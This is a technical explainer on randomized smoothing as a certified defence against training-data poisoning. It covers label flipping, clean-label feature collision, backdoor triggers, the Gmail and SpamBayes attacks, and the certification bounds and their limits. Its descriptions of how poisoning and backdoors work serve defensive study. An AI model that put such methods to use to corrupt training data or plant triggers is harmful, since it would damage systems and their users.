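# Randomized smoothing against data poisoning: how training on perturbed data can certify a model, and where the guarantee ends

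## What is data poisoning, and what would it mean to prove a model safe from it?

Data poisoning means changing part of a machine-learning model's training data to alter how the trained model behaves. It is possible because many systems learn from material that outsiders supply, such as product reviews, web pages or clicks on a "report" button. One defence is randomized smoothing, in which the defender trains many models on randomly perturbed copies of the data and takes their vote. If the vote is clear enough, the defender can prove mathematically that no tampering below a stated size could have changed the outcome.

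Attacks on spam filters are the plainest example of data poisoning. A spam filter is a classifier, a program that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels. It learns from past messages, some of them labelled by users. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reported that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by marking huge amounts of spam as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. When the filter is next retrained, it learns from the false labels, and the line it draws between spam and legitimate mail moves in the spammers' favour. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, count attacks on Gmail's filter among the few documented cases of poisoning outside the laboratory.

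An attacker may not need much data. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a widely used open-source filter, with spam that contained a whole dictionary of ordinary words. Once the filter had trained on this mail, it treated ordinary words as signs of spam and sent legitimate messages to the spam folder. About 100 such messages in a training set of 10,000 made the filter useless. The figure of 1% somewhat understates the tampering, because the messages were enormous. When they made up 2% of the messages, they held six to seven times as many words as all the original mail together. The amount of tampering therefore depends on whether one counts messages or words, and a proof of safety that sets a limit on tampering also has to specify what it counts.

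### Kinds of poisoning

*Label flipping* changes the training labels but not the inputs. The Gmail campaign comes close to this, although the spammers also wrote the mail they mislabelled. In the version researchers study, the inputs are fixed and the attacker chooses which labels to change. This is much worse than the same number of random labelling errors, because the attacker can choose the labels that most affect the result.

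A *clean-label attack* alters training inputs slightly and leaves their labels correct. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes one method, called feature collision. The attacker chooses a target image for the model to misclassify, then takes training images from another class and adjusts their pixels until a neural network's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the target. A penalty on pixel changes keeps each image looking like the original, so a person checking the labels sees nothing wrong. A model trained on these images tends to assign that whole region of its internal space to their class, and so misclassifies the target. Such attacks suit settings where the attacker can supply data but someone else labels it, such as a malware database that accepts files from anyone and labels them using antivirus software.

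A *backdoor attack* makes the model misbehave only when a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, the attacker put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The trained model then put any image with the patch into that class. The model can work normally on images without the patch, so a good score on ordinary test data doesn't rule out a backdoor. The attacker has to control both the training data and the input that carries the trigger, and according to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require this.

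These categories overlap. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks both by what the attacker changes (labels, inputs or both) and by what the attacker wants (general damage, an error on a particular input, or a backdoor). A backdoor attack can therefore also be clean-label.

Poisoning differs from *evasion*, in which the attacker leaves training alone and alters the input to a finished model. In another of Bursztein's Gmail examples, a spammer noticed that when the same attachment part appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer then filled an invisible first part with the names of reputable web domains to fool the filter. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples, and randomized smoothing began as a defence against them.

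### What a proof can promise

A proof of safety needs a *threat model*, which states what the attacker may change and by how much. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) lets the attacker add new training points, up to a fixed fraction of the original number, but not alter existing ones. It uses this limit because systems constantly collect new data, whereas altering old data would require a break-in. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker change a certain number of labels and nothing else. Both papers assume that the attacker knows the defender's algorithm, following the security principle that a defence should not depend on secrecy.

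Most defences come without a proof. An *empirical defence* is tested against particular attacks, and the tests can show only that those attacks failed. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that the space of possible poisoned datasets is nearly limitless, so a defence that withstands a handful of known attacks may still fail against the next one. Stronger attacks have broken many empirical defences. A *certified defence* has a proof that covers every attack inside the threat model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

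Certified defences differ in what they guarantee. Steinhardt and colleagues bounded the average error. Their defender removes training points that lie too far from the centre of their class and trains a linear classifier on the rest. They then computed an approximate upper bound on the damage that any attacker within the threat model could do. With 30% poisoned data added, the bounds on test error were 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The same kind of defence did badly on film reviews, where 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The bounds assume that the dataset is large enough for training error to track test error, and that removing outliers has little effect on the clean data. The image results also assume that the defender knows the true centre of each class. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the poisoned data, 30% poison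 raised the error on the digits to 40%.

Even if a 7% ceiling on error is sound, the attacker may be able to choose which cases fall within that 7%. A spammer with one profitable message needs only that message to get through, whatever the filter's average error. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore sought a separate guarantee for each prediction, which they call pointwise. Theirs was the first defence against any type of data poisoning to provide one.

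A *certificate*, in this pointwise sense, is a proof that no attack within the threat model can change a given prediction. It may hold with certainty or with a stated high probability. The *certified radius* is the largest amount of tampering for which the certificate holds, say 50 changed labels. The defender computes this radius from the available training set, which may already be poisoned. If the attacker changed at most 50 labels, the certificate still applies, because the clean set is within 50 changes of the poisoned one. Training on the clean data would therefore have produced the same prediction.

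A certified prediction can still be wrong. In *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, an informal account of the method, Rosenfeld (2020) writes that "if it's wrong, it would have been wrong anyways". He thinks this type of guarantee suits decisions such as loans or parole, where somebody might tamper with the data to force a particular outcome. But even a useless model can have a large radius. A filter that labels every message "not spam" has an unlimited radius on all of them. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius. It cannot rise as the radius grows.

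A missing certificate does not prove that an attack exists. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, distinguish exact methods, which determine whether a successful attack exists, from conservative ones, which either rule it out or leave the question open. Exact methods had not by then scaled beyond moderate-sized networks. Smoothing is conservative, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on a model's true robustness and may be well below it.

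### Randomized smoothing at test time

The method first appeared as a defence against evasion. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) took the idea from differential privacy, which adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record can shift the distribution of results only slightly. They treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. If noise limits how far changing a few pixels can shift the distribution of outputs, it also limits how far an attacker who changes those pixels can shift it. This gave the first certified defence that worked on large networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Li and colleagues later tightened the guarantee, and Cohen and colleagues then found exactly how tight it could be.

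Their procedure is short. Take a finished classifier f and a test image x. Add Gaussian noise (random values from a bell curve) with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run f on the result and write down the label. Repeat with fresh noise many times, and output the label that came up most often. Let pA be the share of the vote that goes to the winner and pB the share of the runner-up. The winner then stays the same for every altered image whose distance from x is less than

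R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Distance here is the *l2 norm* of the alteration, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability back to the matching z. Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.3, and the value grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. With σ = 0.5, a 60–40 vote gives a radius of about 0.13, a 90–10 vote gives 0.64 and a 99–1 vote gives 1.16.

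A small change to x cannot overturn a lopsided vote. The noisy copies of x form a round cloud centred on x, and the noisy copies of the attacked image form an identical cloud, shifted by the attacker's change. If that shift is small compared with σ, the two clouds overlap almost completely, and nearly any noisy image in one could just as well have come from the other. The classifier receives only the noisy image, so it cannot treat the two cases differently. The attacker has made some noisy images a little more likely and others a little less, which can change only a limited number of votes.

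Cohen and colleagues showed that, with two labels, an attacker's change flips the most votes when the classifier's boundary is flat and at right angles to the change, because the cloud of noisy inputs then moves straight across it. In this worst case, a change of length d lowers the winner's share from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ). A 90% majority falls to 61% after a change of length σ, and to one half when d reaches 1.28σ, which is the radius the formula gives for a 90–10 vote. If only f's vote shares are known, no formula can guarantee a larger radius, because for any change longer than R, some classifier with those shares would have its vote flipped.

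Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 more to find a safe lower bound on its share of the vote, and they assigned the rest to the runner-up. If the lower bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The resulting certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds, and even a unanimous vote of 100,000 certifies a radius of only about 4σ.

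With the best noise level for each radius, certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0, 19% at 2.0 and 12% at 3.0. The best noise level for the smallest radius was σ = 0.25, and that classifier got 67% of the images right when there was no attack. Accuracy without an attack was 57% at σ = 0.5, the best level for the two middle radii, and 44% at σ = 1, the best level for the largest.

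These radii are small. A radius of 1.0 allows the attacker to change one pixel over its full range of brightness, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. Adding more noise makes it possible to certify larger changes, but it lowers ordinary accuracy because it hides detail that the classifier needs, even though the base classifier was trained on noisy images.

### From test images to training sets

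The proof above works for any function f that returns a label, however complicated, not just an image classifier. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw that training a model and then using it is such a function. Its input is the entire training set together with the test example, and its output is the predicted label. An attacker who poisons the data changes this function's input, much as an evader changes an image, so the defender can respond by adding noise to the training data.

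The function being smoothed now includes the ordinary training procedure, called the *base learner*, which the defender runs many times on randomized data. The *smoothed classifier* outputs the label that these models predict most often. The noise must suit the attack. Against label flipping, the defender flips training labels at random, and the certified radius is a number of labels. Against altered inputs or triggers, the defender can add Gaussian noise to the training inputs. Two other works from early 2020, *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) and *RAB* (2020), applied smoothing to backdoors, and *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* (2026) still smooths the "joint training-inference procedure".

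Randomized smoothing is difficult to apply to poisoning because each vote requires training a new model from scratch, whereas at test time a vote only requires running a trained network once on a noisy image. A meaningful bound takes thousands of votes, which Rosenfeld called "wildly intractable" if done naively.

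## How can noise in the training labels produce a guarantee?

Rosenfeld and colleagues worked out the full argument for label flipping, the kind of poisoning with the simplest arithmetic. With two labels, 0 and 1, an attacker can only flip a training example's label, and the defender's noise does the same at random. The defender picks a probability q below one half and makes noisy copies of the training set, flipping each label independently with probability q and leaving the inputs unchanged. The defender then trains one model on each copy, and the models vote on the test example.

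### From overlapping training sets to a bound

Suppose an attacker changes a single label, marking a spam email as legitimate. With q = 0.1, a noisy copy of the original labels marks this email as spam 90% of the time, while a noisy copy of the attacked labels does so 10% of the time. A spam label on this email is therefore nine-to-one evidence that the copy came from the original labels. With q = 0.4, the probabilities are 60% and 40%, so the evidence is only three to two. The other labels provide no evidence about which version was copied, because they are the same in both versions and the noise affects them in the same way.

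As with noisy images, an attack can't change how any particular copy votes, only how often each copy turns up. Let p be the winner's share of the vote across all possible noisy copies of the original labels, not only those the defender trains on. To overturn the prediction, the attacker has to make copies that vote against the winner common enough to bring the winner's share down to one half. If changing r labels cannot do that, the prediction is safe.

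Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote every smoothing guarantee as a comparison of a distance between the two distributions of noisy data with an allowance that depends only on p. If the distance is within the allowance, the winner stays the same for any base learner. In the Gaussian guarantee of Cohen and colleagues, for example, the distance with two labels is the length of the alteration divided by σ, and the allowance is Φ⁻¹(p).

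For labels, they measured the distance by the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Write μ for the distribution of noisy copies of the original labels and ρ for that of noisy copies of the attacked labels. Then

KL(ρ‖μ) = Σ ρ(z) log(ρ(z)/μ(z)),

where z runs over all possible noisy copies and the logarithm is the natural one. In words: draw a copy from ρ, work out how many times likelier it is under ρ than under μ, take the logarithm, and average over many draws. The result is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A general bound, due to Dvijotham and colleagues, guarantees that the winner does not change as long as

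KL(ρ‖μ) ≤ −½ log(4p(1−p)).

The right-hand side has a short derivation. Training a model on a noisy copy and recording its vote reduces the copy to a single yes or no. Discarding information never makes two distributions easier to tell apart, so the divergence between the votes with and without the attack is at most the divergence between the corresponding distributions of noisy copies. A successful attack has to bring the vote to 50–50 or worse. The divergence between a 50–50 vote and a vote of p to 1−p is ½ log(½/p) + ½ log(½/(1−p)), which simplifies to the expression above. If the divergence between the distributions of copies is smaller than this, the attack cannot have brought the vote to 50–50.

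The allowance grows slowly as the vote becomes more lopsided, from 0.02 for a 60–40 vote to 0.51 for 90–10 and 1.61 for 99–1.

### What each flipped label costs

The noise hits each label independently, so the divergences of the separate labels add up. A label that the attacker left alone adds nothing. A label that the attacker flipped adds (1−2q) log((1−q)/q). Multiplying by r and comparing with the allowance gives the number of flips that the defender can certify:

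r ≤ log(4p(1−p)) / (2(1−2q) log(q/(1−q))),

rounded down to a whole number. Both logarithms are negative, so the result is positive. The formula counts the flips and ignores which labels they hit, so it covers an attacker who finds the r most damaging labels in the whole training set.

A vote of p = 0.99 has an allowance of 1.61. At q = 0.1 each flip uses 1.76, so the vote certifies no flips. At q = 0.4 each flip uses only 0.081, so the same vote certifies 19, but a 99–1 vote is much harder to get when 40% of the labels in every copy are wrong. At q = 0.5 a flip would use none of the allowance, but the labels would be random, so models trained on them would have no common signal to learn. The defender has to look for a noise level in between, and the best one depends on how well the base learner tolerates wrong labels.

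Each flipped label weakens the guarantee more when there are more classes. With K classes, the noise replaces a label with one of the K−1 others at random, and each flip by an attacker adds a KL divergence of (1 − Kq/(K−1)) log((1−q)(K−1)/q). For ten classes and q = 0.1 that is 3.9, more than double the two-class figure, because the noise produces any particular wrong label only about 1% of the time and so does less to mask the attacker's flip.

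### Why counting votes proves so little

Computing p exactly would require training a model on every possible noisy copy, which nobody can do. The obvious substitute is to train N models, count their votes and use a safe lower bound on p, as Cohen and colleagues did for images.

Even in the best case, this method certifies very few flips. Suppose the defender trains 1,000 models, all of them agree, and the defender accepts a 0.001 chance of error. If the true share were x, the chance of 1,000 agreeing votes would be x¹⁰⁰⁰. This equals 0.001 when x is 0.9931, so the defender can conclude only that p is at least 0.9931. At q = 0.1, that certifies one flip. Ten thousand unanimous models also certify one, and a million certify two. Each tenfold increase in the number of models adds about two thirds of a flip.

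This ceiling comes from the number of votes, not the robustness of the models. The true p may be far closer to 1, but N votes can't rule out dissenting copies much rarer than one in N. Heavier noise would raise the ceiling (at q = 0.4, the same 1,000 votes would certify 22 flips), but it makes unanimity unlikely. The computation needed for retraining, which Rosenfeld called intractable, is therefore only part of the problem. Even with unlimited computing, a defender would need about 7 × 10²⁰ unanimous votes to prove that p is at least 1 − 10⁻²⁰, which certifies 12 flips at q = 0.1.

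### Replacing the vote with a calculation

Rosenfeld and colleagues got round both problems by choosing a very simple base learner. It has a fixed feature extractor, h, which turns each input into a short list of numbers, and a linear rule on top. Only the linear rule is trained on the labels. It is trained by least squares, which chooses the coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between the rule's outputs and the 0/1 labels. If the output for a test example is at least ½, the prediction is 1. With two classes, least squares is equivalent to Fisher's linear discriminant, a standard classification method, and it works well in practice.

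Let X be the table of training features, with one row per example, and y the column of training labels. The fitted coefficients are (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, and the output for a test input x is

αᵀy = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ, with α = X(XᵀX)⁻¹h(x)ᵀ.

The prediction is thus a weighted sum of the training labels. The weight αᵢ is the influence of training label i on the prediction for this test example. Because the weights depend only on the inputs, the defender can compute them once. "Retraining" on a new set of noisy labels then takes one weighted sum, whereas retraining a neural network would take hours.

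That makes voting cheap, and the same structure makes voting unnecessary. The losing share of the vote is the probability that the weighted sum of the noisy labels y′ falls on the wrong side of ½. When the winner is 1, the Chernoff inequality, a standard tool for bounding the probability of rare events, gives

P(αᵀy′ ≤ ½) ≤ min over t > 0 of e^(t/2) × E[e^(−tα₁y′₁)] × … × E[e^(−tαₙy′ₙ)].

For any positive t, the quantity e^(t(½ − αᵀy′)) is above zero, and it is at least 1 whenever the sum αᵀy′ is ½ or less. Its average is therefore at least the probability that the sum is ½ or less. Because the noise flips each label independently, this average splits into a product of n averages, each over only two possible labels. The defender then searches for the t that minimizes the product, which is a quick one-dimensional problem.

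In a toy case with 100 training examples, all with label 1 and weight 0.01, the output is the average label. With q = 0.1, a noisy copy flips about 10 labels, and the resulting model votes wrong only if the copy flips about 50 or more. The Chernoff bound on the losing share is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. With that bound, the formula gives 14 certified flips, compared with one from counting the votes of 1,000 models.

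The final procedure contains no random sampling, so its certificates hold with certainty, not just with high probability. On most of their datasets, Rosenfeld and colleagues noticed no difference between the time to certify an input and the time a neural network took to classify one. With ten classes they had to compare classes in pairs, which is slower but easy to spread over many processors.

In practice they replaced XᵀX with XᵀX + λI to penalise large coefficients. Without the penalty, their classifier for handwritten digits was almost perfect on clean data but certified far fewer flips, because its votes were much less lopsided. The way they chose λ seems to leave a small gap in the guarantee. They set it partly from how well an initial fit matched the training labels, and an attacker can change that fit by flipping labels. The proof treats the weights α as fixed, so strictly it needs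 a λ chosen without the suspect labels.

### What the experiments certified

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested the method on images and film reviews. For two of the image tasks, they also attacked an undefended neural network to measure how many label flips it took to change each prediction. They let the attacker poison the training set separately for each test example, which is a harsher test than requiring one poisoned dataset to fool the classifier on all of them at once.

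The clearest result came from Dogfish, a task of telling dogs from fish with 1,800 training images and 600 test images. The features came from a network trained on ImageNet with every dog and fish removed, so they didn't depend on the labels the attacker could flip. An attacker able to flip 23 training labels, or 1.3% of them, could change the undefended network's prediction on more than 99% of the test images. With the same 23 flips allowed, the smoothed classifier was correct and certified on 81.3% of the test images. Its certified accuracy was still 52% at 100 flips.

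MNIST 1/7 is the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s. It had 13,007 training images, and the features came from a small network trained on the other eight digits. The table gives accuracy in percent after different numbers of label flips.

| | 1 flip | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended network, under attack | 99.0 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| Certified, q = 0.3 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 40.9 |
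| Certified, q = 0.4 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 50.7 |
| Certified, q = 0.475 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

The figures for the undefended network are the best it could do under attack, since a cleverer attack would lower them, and Rosenfeld and colleagues call their own attacks rudimentary. The certified figures are the worst the smoothed classifier could do. At 500 flips, just under 4% of the labels, the smoothed classifier is therefore at least 28 points better. At 100 flips, the figures don't show which classifier is more robust.

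The table also shows the trade-off between noise and accuracy. The noisiest classifier's certified accuracy falls only nine points, from 73% at 1 flip to 64% at 2,000. Always giving the same answer would score about 50% on this task, and no attacker could lower that score. Certifying 64% is a real improvement on that baseline, but the classifier is still not very useful.

CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is harder. Here Rosenfeld and colleagues learned the features from the 50,000 training images with SimCLR, a method that uses no labels. Certified accuracy was 72% at one flip and 50% at 175 flips, and it stayed above the 10% of random guessing up to 427, a little under 1% of the training set. These figures are for q = 0.012. (The main text prints 0.12, but the table of results has 0.012, and its numbers match.)

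Results were worst on the film reviews, as they had been for Steinhardt and colleagues. Rosenfeld and colleagues represented each review by the average of ready-made numerical codes for its words, most of which carry little information about whether the reviewer liked the film. Without an attack, the classifier got about 79% of reviews right. Against 100 flipped labels out of 25,000, the best certified accuracy was 54%, barely better than giving every review the same label.

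### The features have to come from somewhere safe

The proof treats X as fixed while the labels vary, so only the linear rule can learn from the suspect labels, as was the case in each experiment. If the defender also trained the feature extractor on those labels, an attacker who flipped some of them would change X, and the certificate would no longer apply.

This is less restrictive than it sounds against pure label flipping, because the attacker can't change the inputs and the defender can safely learn features from them without labels, as with CIFAR-10. A defender can also use a network trained on other data, but then has to trust that data. The quality of the features limits what the method can certify. For MNIST with all ten digits, there were no other digits to learn from, so Rosenfeld and colleagues used 30 statistical components extracted from the images. Certified accuracy at a single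 flip was only 57%, on a dataset that ordinary neural networks classify easily.

Dogfish had only 1,800 images, too few to learn deep features without labels. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead used simpler features learned from small patches of the images, and the certificates were noticeably weaker than with the pre-trained network.

### How much is the noise contributing?

On Dogfish, the best results came at q = 0.0001, the smallest noise level tried. With 1,800 labels, about five in six noisy copies at that level contain no flipped labels, so the smoothed classifier is practically the same as the plain least-squares classifier. Most of its robustness must come from the least-squares fit on good features, and the noise mainly makes a proof possible. The comparison with the undefended network therefore partly reflects the difference between the two base learners.

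By the formula above, certifying 23 flips at this noise level requires a losing share below about 10⁻¹⁸⁴, which is too small to establish by sampling. The direct calculation needed special software for high-precision arithmetic, and it became too slow to run below q = 0.0001.

The KL formula is also loose, because it has to hold for any two distributions with a given divergence, and two sets of flipped labels have far more structure than that. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had already derived exact bounds for test inputs made of discrete values, and Rosenfeld and colleagues pointed out that the same counting works for training labels. For one flip at q = 0.1, the bound is easy to work out by hand. In the worst case, every dissenting copy is one in which the noise has already flipped the label the attacker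 targets. The attack makes those copies nine times as common, so the dissenting share grows at most ninefold and stays below one half if it began below 5.6%. A vote of p = 0.945 is therefore enough to certify the prediction against one flip, while the KL formula requires 0.9925.

For larger numbers of flips, the exact bound certifies roughly twice as many as the KL formula for the same vote, though calculating it can take a lot of computation. In the toy case with 100 equal weights, the exact bound certifies 27 flips and the KL formula certifies 14. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* gets exact bounds of this kind by replacing KL with other $f$-divergences.

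Even 27 is too low for the toy case. An attacker has to flip more than half of the 100 labels to bring the average from 1 to below ½, so the prediction stays the same after 50 flips. The exact radius can be found without noise whenever a prediction is a weighted sum of labels. The best attack flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side, starting with the largest contribution, until the sum crosses the threshold, and counting those flips gives the radius. Rosenfeld and colleagues used nearly this ranking to attack their own classifier. On the digits, its accuracy under attack was within ten points of the certified accuracy, and the gap was smaller at lower noise.

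Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) turned the ranking into a certificate in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*. The certificate requires sorting the training labels for each test example, and it is exact, whereas smoothing is conservative. It covers kernel regression, which includes the penalised least-squares rule of Rosenfeld and colleagues as long as λ is fixed. It also covers some very wide neural networks, because training them amounts to a form of kernel regression in the limit of infinite width. For networks of ordinary width, the certificate is only approximate. On CIFAR-10, again with SimCLR features, some test images stayed certified against up to 1,000 label flips, or 2% of the training set.

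Label smoothing therefore seems unnecessary for the one base learner on which it takes little compute. Its supposed advantage is that the argument works for any learner, including a deep network, whose prediction is not a weighted sum of labels. But with a deep network the defender has to count votes again, and a thousand votes certify one flip at q = 0.1. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe the method of Rosenfeld and colleagues as limited to linear classifiers, which is fair in practice, although the proof has no such limit.

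The most recent test with networks trained in the ordinary way was also discouraging. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using $f$-Divergences* reports experiments on whether noise in the labels and inputs certified more than sampling alone when the attacker could alter both. The experiments used 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, each trained on a small random sample of the data, at the same 0.001 error rate as above. Label noise helped only on the two-class versions of the tasks, and did more harm than good with all ten classes. The paper's explanation is that an image still carries a lot of information after noise is added to its pixels, whereas a label is a single item and the learner's only source of information about what the image is.

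Rosenfeld and colleagues also suggested that their defence was the first certified one against clean-label attacks. They reasoned that altering an image until it no longer fits its label is equivalent to altering the label until it no longer fits the image. The proof doesn't support this equivalence. An altered image changes a row of X, and through XᵀX it can change the weight of every label in the training set. The certificate covers only different labellings of the same X, so a guarantee against altered images needs noise in the images.

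## How are altered training inputs and backdoor triggers covered?

The two groups that applied smoothing to backdoors in early 2020 chose different things to randomize, and so ended up with different guarantees.

### An early attempt

*Backdoor Learning* (2020), a survey of backdoor attacks and defences, credits the first step to Wang, Cao and colleagues in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They randomized everything a backdoor attacker can change, namely the pixels of the training images, the training labels and the pixels of the test image. They reduced each pixel to black or white, so every item had two possible values, and the noise switched each item with probability 0.1. The certificate holds as long as the total number of items the attacker changes stays within a limit, wherever those items are.

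Wang and colleagues tested this on distinguishing handwritten 1s from 7s, with 100 training images and 10,000 small neural networks. The smoothed classifier was correct and certified against two changes on 36% of the test images. Those two changes are the total allowed across the 78,400 training pixels, the 100 labels and the 784 pixels of the test image. Even the smallest backdoor of the usual kind requires three changes: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image.

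The number of votes set the limit, so better networks could not have raised it. By the same exact counting used for label flips, three changes can make dissenting copies up to 9³ = 729 times as common. Even if all ten thousand votes agree, the true dissenting share could still be as high as 0.00069, and 729 times that is just over one half. Wang and colleagues concluded that certification was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effect.

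### How RAB works

*RAB*, by Weber, Xu and colleagues, addresses a narrower task. Its procedure, also called RAB, adds Gaussian noise to the training images and leaves the labels unchanged.

The defender makes N copies of the training set, which may be poisoned. In each copy, the defender adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every image, then trains one model on the result. The defender computes a hash of the trained model's file, a number that depends on the file's entire contents, and uses it to seed a random generator. The generator produces one noise image, which the defender stores with the model.

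To classify a test image, the defender runs each model on the image plus that model's stored noise and counts the votes. The counts give a lower bound, pA, on the winner's share and an upper bound, pB, on the runner-up's. The defender also has to specify the size of the trigger to guard against and the number of training images that carry it. The procedure outputs the winner if the certified radius is large enough for that attack, and abstains otherwise.

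Each model has trained only on noisy images, so it is less accurate on clean ones. Adding the stored noise to the test image removes this mismatch. Generating the noise from the hash keeps the proof simple, because the noise is then fixed once the model is trained. Training the model, adding the noise and predicting a label therefore still form one fixed function of the noisy training set and the test image, and the proof applies to any such function.

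On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, certified accuracy at small radii was about 80% with the stored noise and about 20% without it. The experiment shows how much certified accuracy drops when a model is trained on noisy images and tested on clean ones. Weber and colleagues present the result as evidence that applying smoothing directly, as Wang and colleagues had done, gives weak certificates, and *Backdoor Learning* repeats the point. But Wang and colleagues also put noise on the test image, so their method did not have this mismatch.

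### How well could anyone tell the two datasets apart?

The proof relies on the statistical problem of deciding whether a single noisy training set came from the clean data or the poisoned data. The decision can be wrong by raising a false alarm on clean data or by missing the poison. The best strategy is to calculate how many times likelier the noisy dataset is with the poison than without it, and to raise the alarm when this ratio passes a threshold. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, shows that no other strategy with the same rate of false alarms misses the poison less often.

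Training a model can serve as a strategy of this kind, though usually a poor one. Train on the noisy dataset, classify the test image, and raise the alarm if the label differs from the usual winner. On clean data, this gives a false alarm with probability 1 − pA. On poisoned data, it cannot raise the alarm more often than the best strategy with the same false-alarm rate. The attack therefore cannot push the winner's share of the vote below the rate at which the best strategy misses the poison. The same reasoning limits how far the runner-up's share can rise. If the winner's lowest possible share is above the runner-up's highest, the prediction is safe. (The defender has only the possibly poisoned data and so runs the argument in the other direction, which gives the same answer for Gaussian noise.)

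For Gaussian noise, the best strategy is easy to describe. Write the whole training set as one long list of pixel values, which for the 60,000 images of MNIST has 47 million entries. The attack shifts this list by some distance in some direction. Only the noisy list's position along that direction says anything about whether the shift is there, because in every other direction the two cases look the same. The problem therefore comes down to telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation σ whose centres are a distance D apart. If δᵢ is the change to training image i and ‖δᵢ‖ is its l2 norm, then

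D = √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖² + … + ‖δₙ‖²).

The best strategy with false-alarm rate 1 − pA misses the poison with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − D/σ). Comparing this with the matching limit for the runner-up shows that the prediction is safe whenever

D < (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the formula Cohen and colleagues proved for a single noisy test image, with the entire training set replacing the image.

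Weber and colleagues also proved that the bound is tight, as it is for test images. The worst-case base learner in their proof is the best detector, which measures how far the noisy dataset lies along the attacker's direction and picks a label accordingly. No ordinary training procedure works this way, so a real network may withstand much larger attacks than the bound certifies.

The number of poisoned images a certificate can cover depends heavily on the shape of the noise. Weber and colleagues also derived a bound for uniform noise, where every value in a fixed range is equally likely. The noisy copies of a dataset then fill a box instead of a round cloud. Even a unanimous vote certifies nothing unless the clean and poisoned boxes share more than half their volume, and each poisoned image shrinks the shared volume by a further factor. Suppose a trigger changes one pixel by 0.1, on a scale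 where black is 0 and white is 1. With a standard deviation of 0.5, uniform noise can certify against this trigger in at most 11 training images, however many models vote, while Gaussian noise can certify against it in 151, given 1,000 unanimous votes.

### One budget for the whole dataset

The limit on D applies to the changes in all the training images combined. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, it is 0.64. An attacker who alters one image can change it by up to 0.64 without overturning the prediction. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over 100 images, the limit is 0.064 per image, equivalent to changing one pixel by 16 of its 255 brightness steps. If the attacker spreads it evenly over all 60,000 images in MNIST, the limit is 0.0026 per image, less than one brightness step in one pixel.

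A more lopsided vote certifies a larger total perturbation, but the number of votes again limits how large it can be. With σ = 0.5, 1,000 models certify a total l2 perturbation of at most about 1.23, even when their vote is unanimous. Adding a white three-by-three-pixel patch to a black corner of a single training image exceeds that limit, because the patch has an l2 norm of 3.

If r images carry the same trigger, the total size of the attack is √r times the size of the trigger. Quadrupling the number of poisoned images therefore halves the size of the largest trigger the defender can certify against. The square root appears because each poisoned image carries weak evidence of the trigger with its own independent noise, and a detector that combines r such images has evidence √r times as strong.

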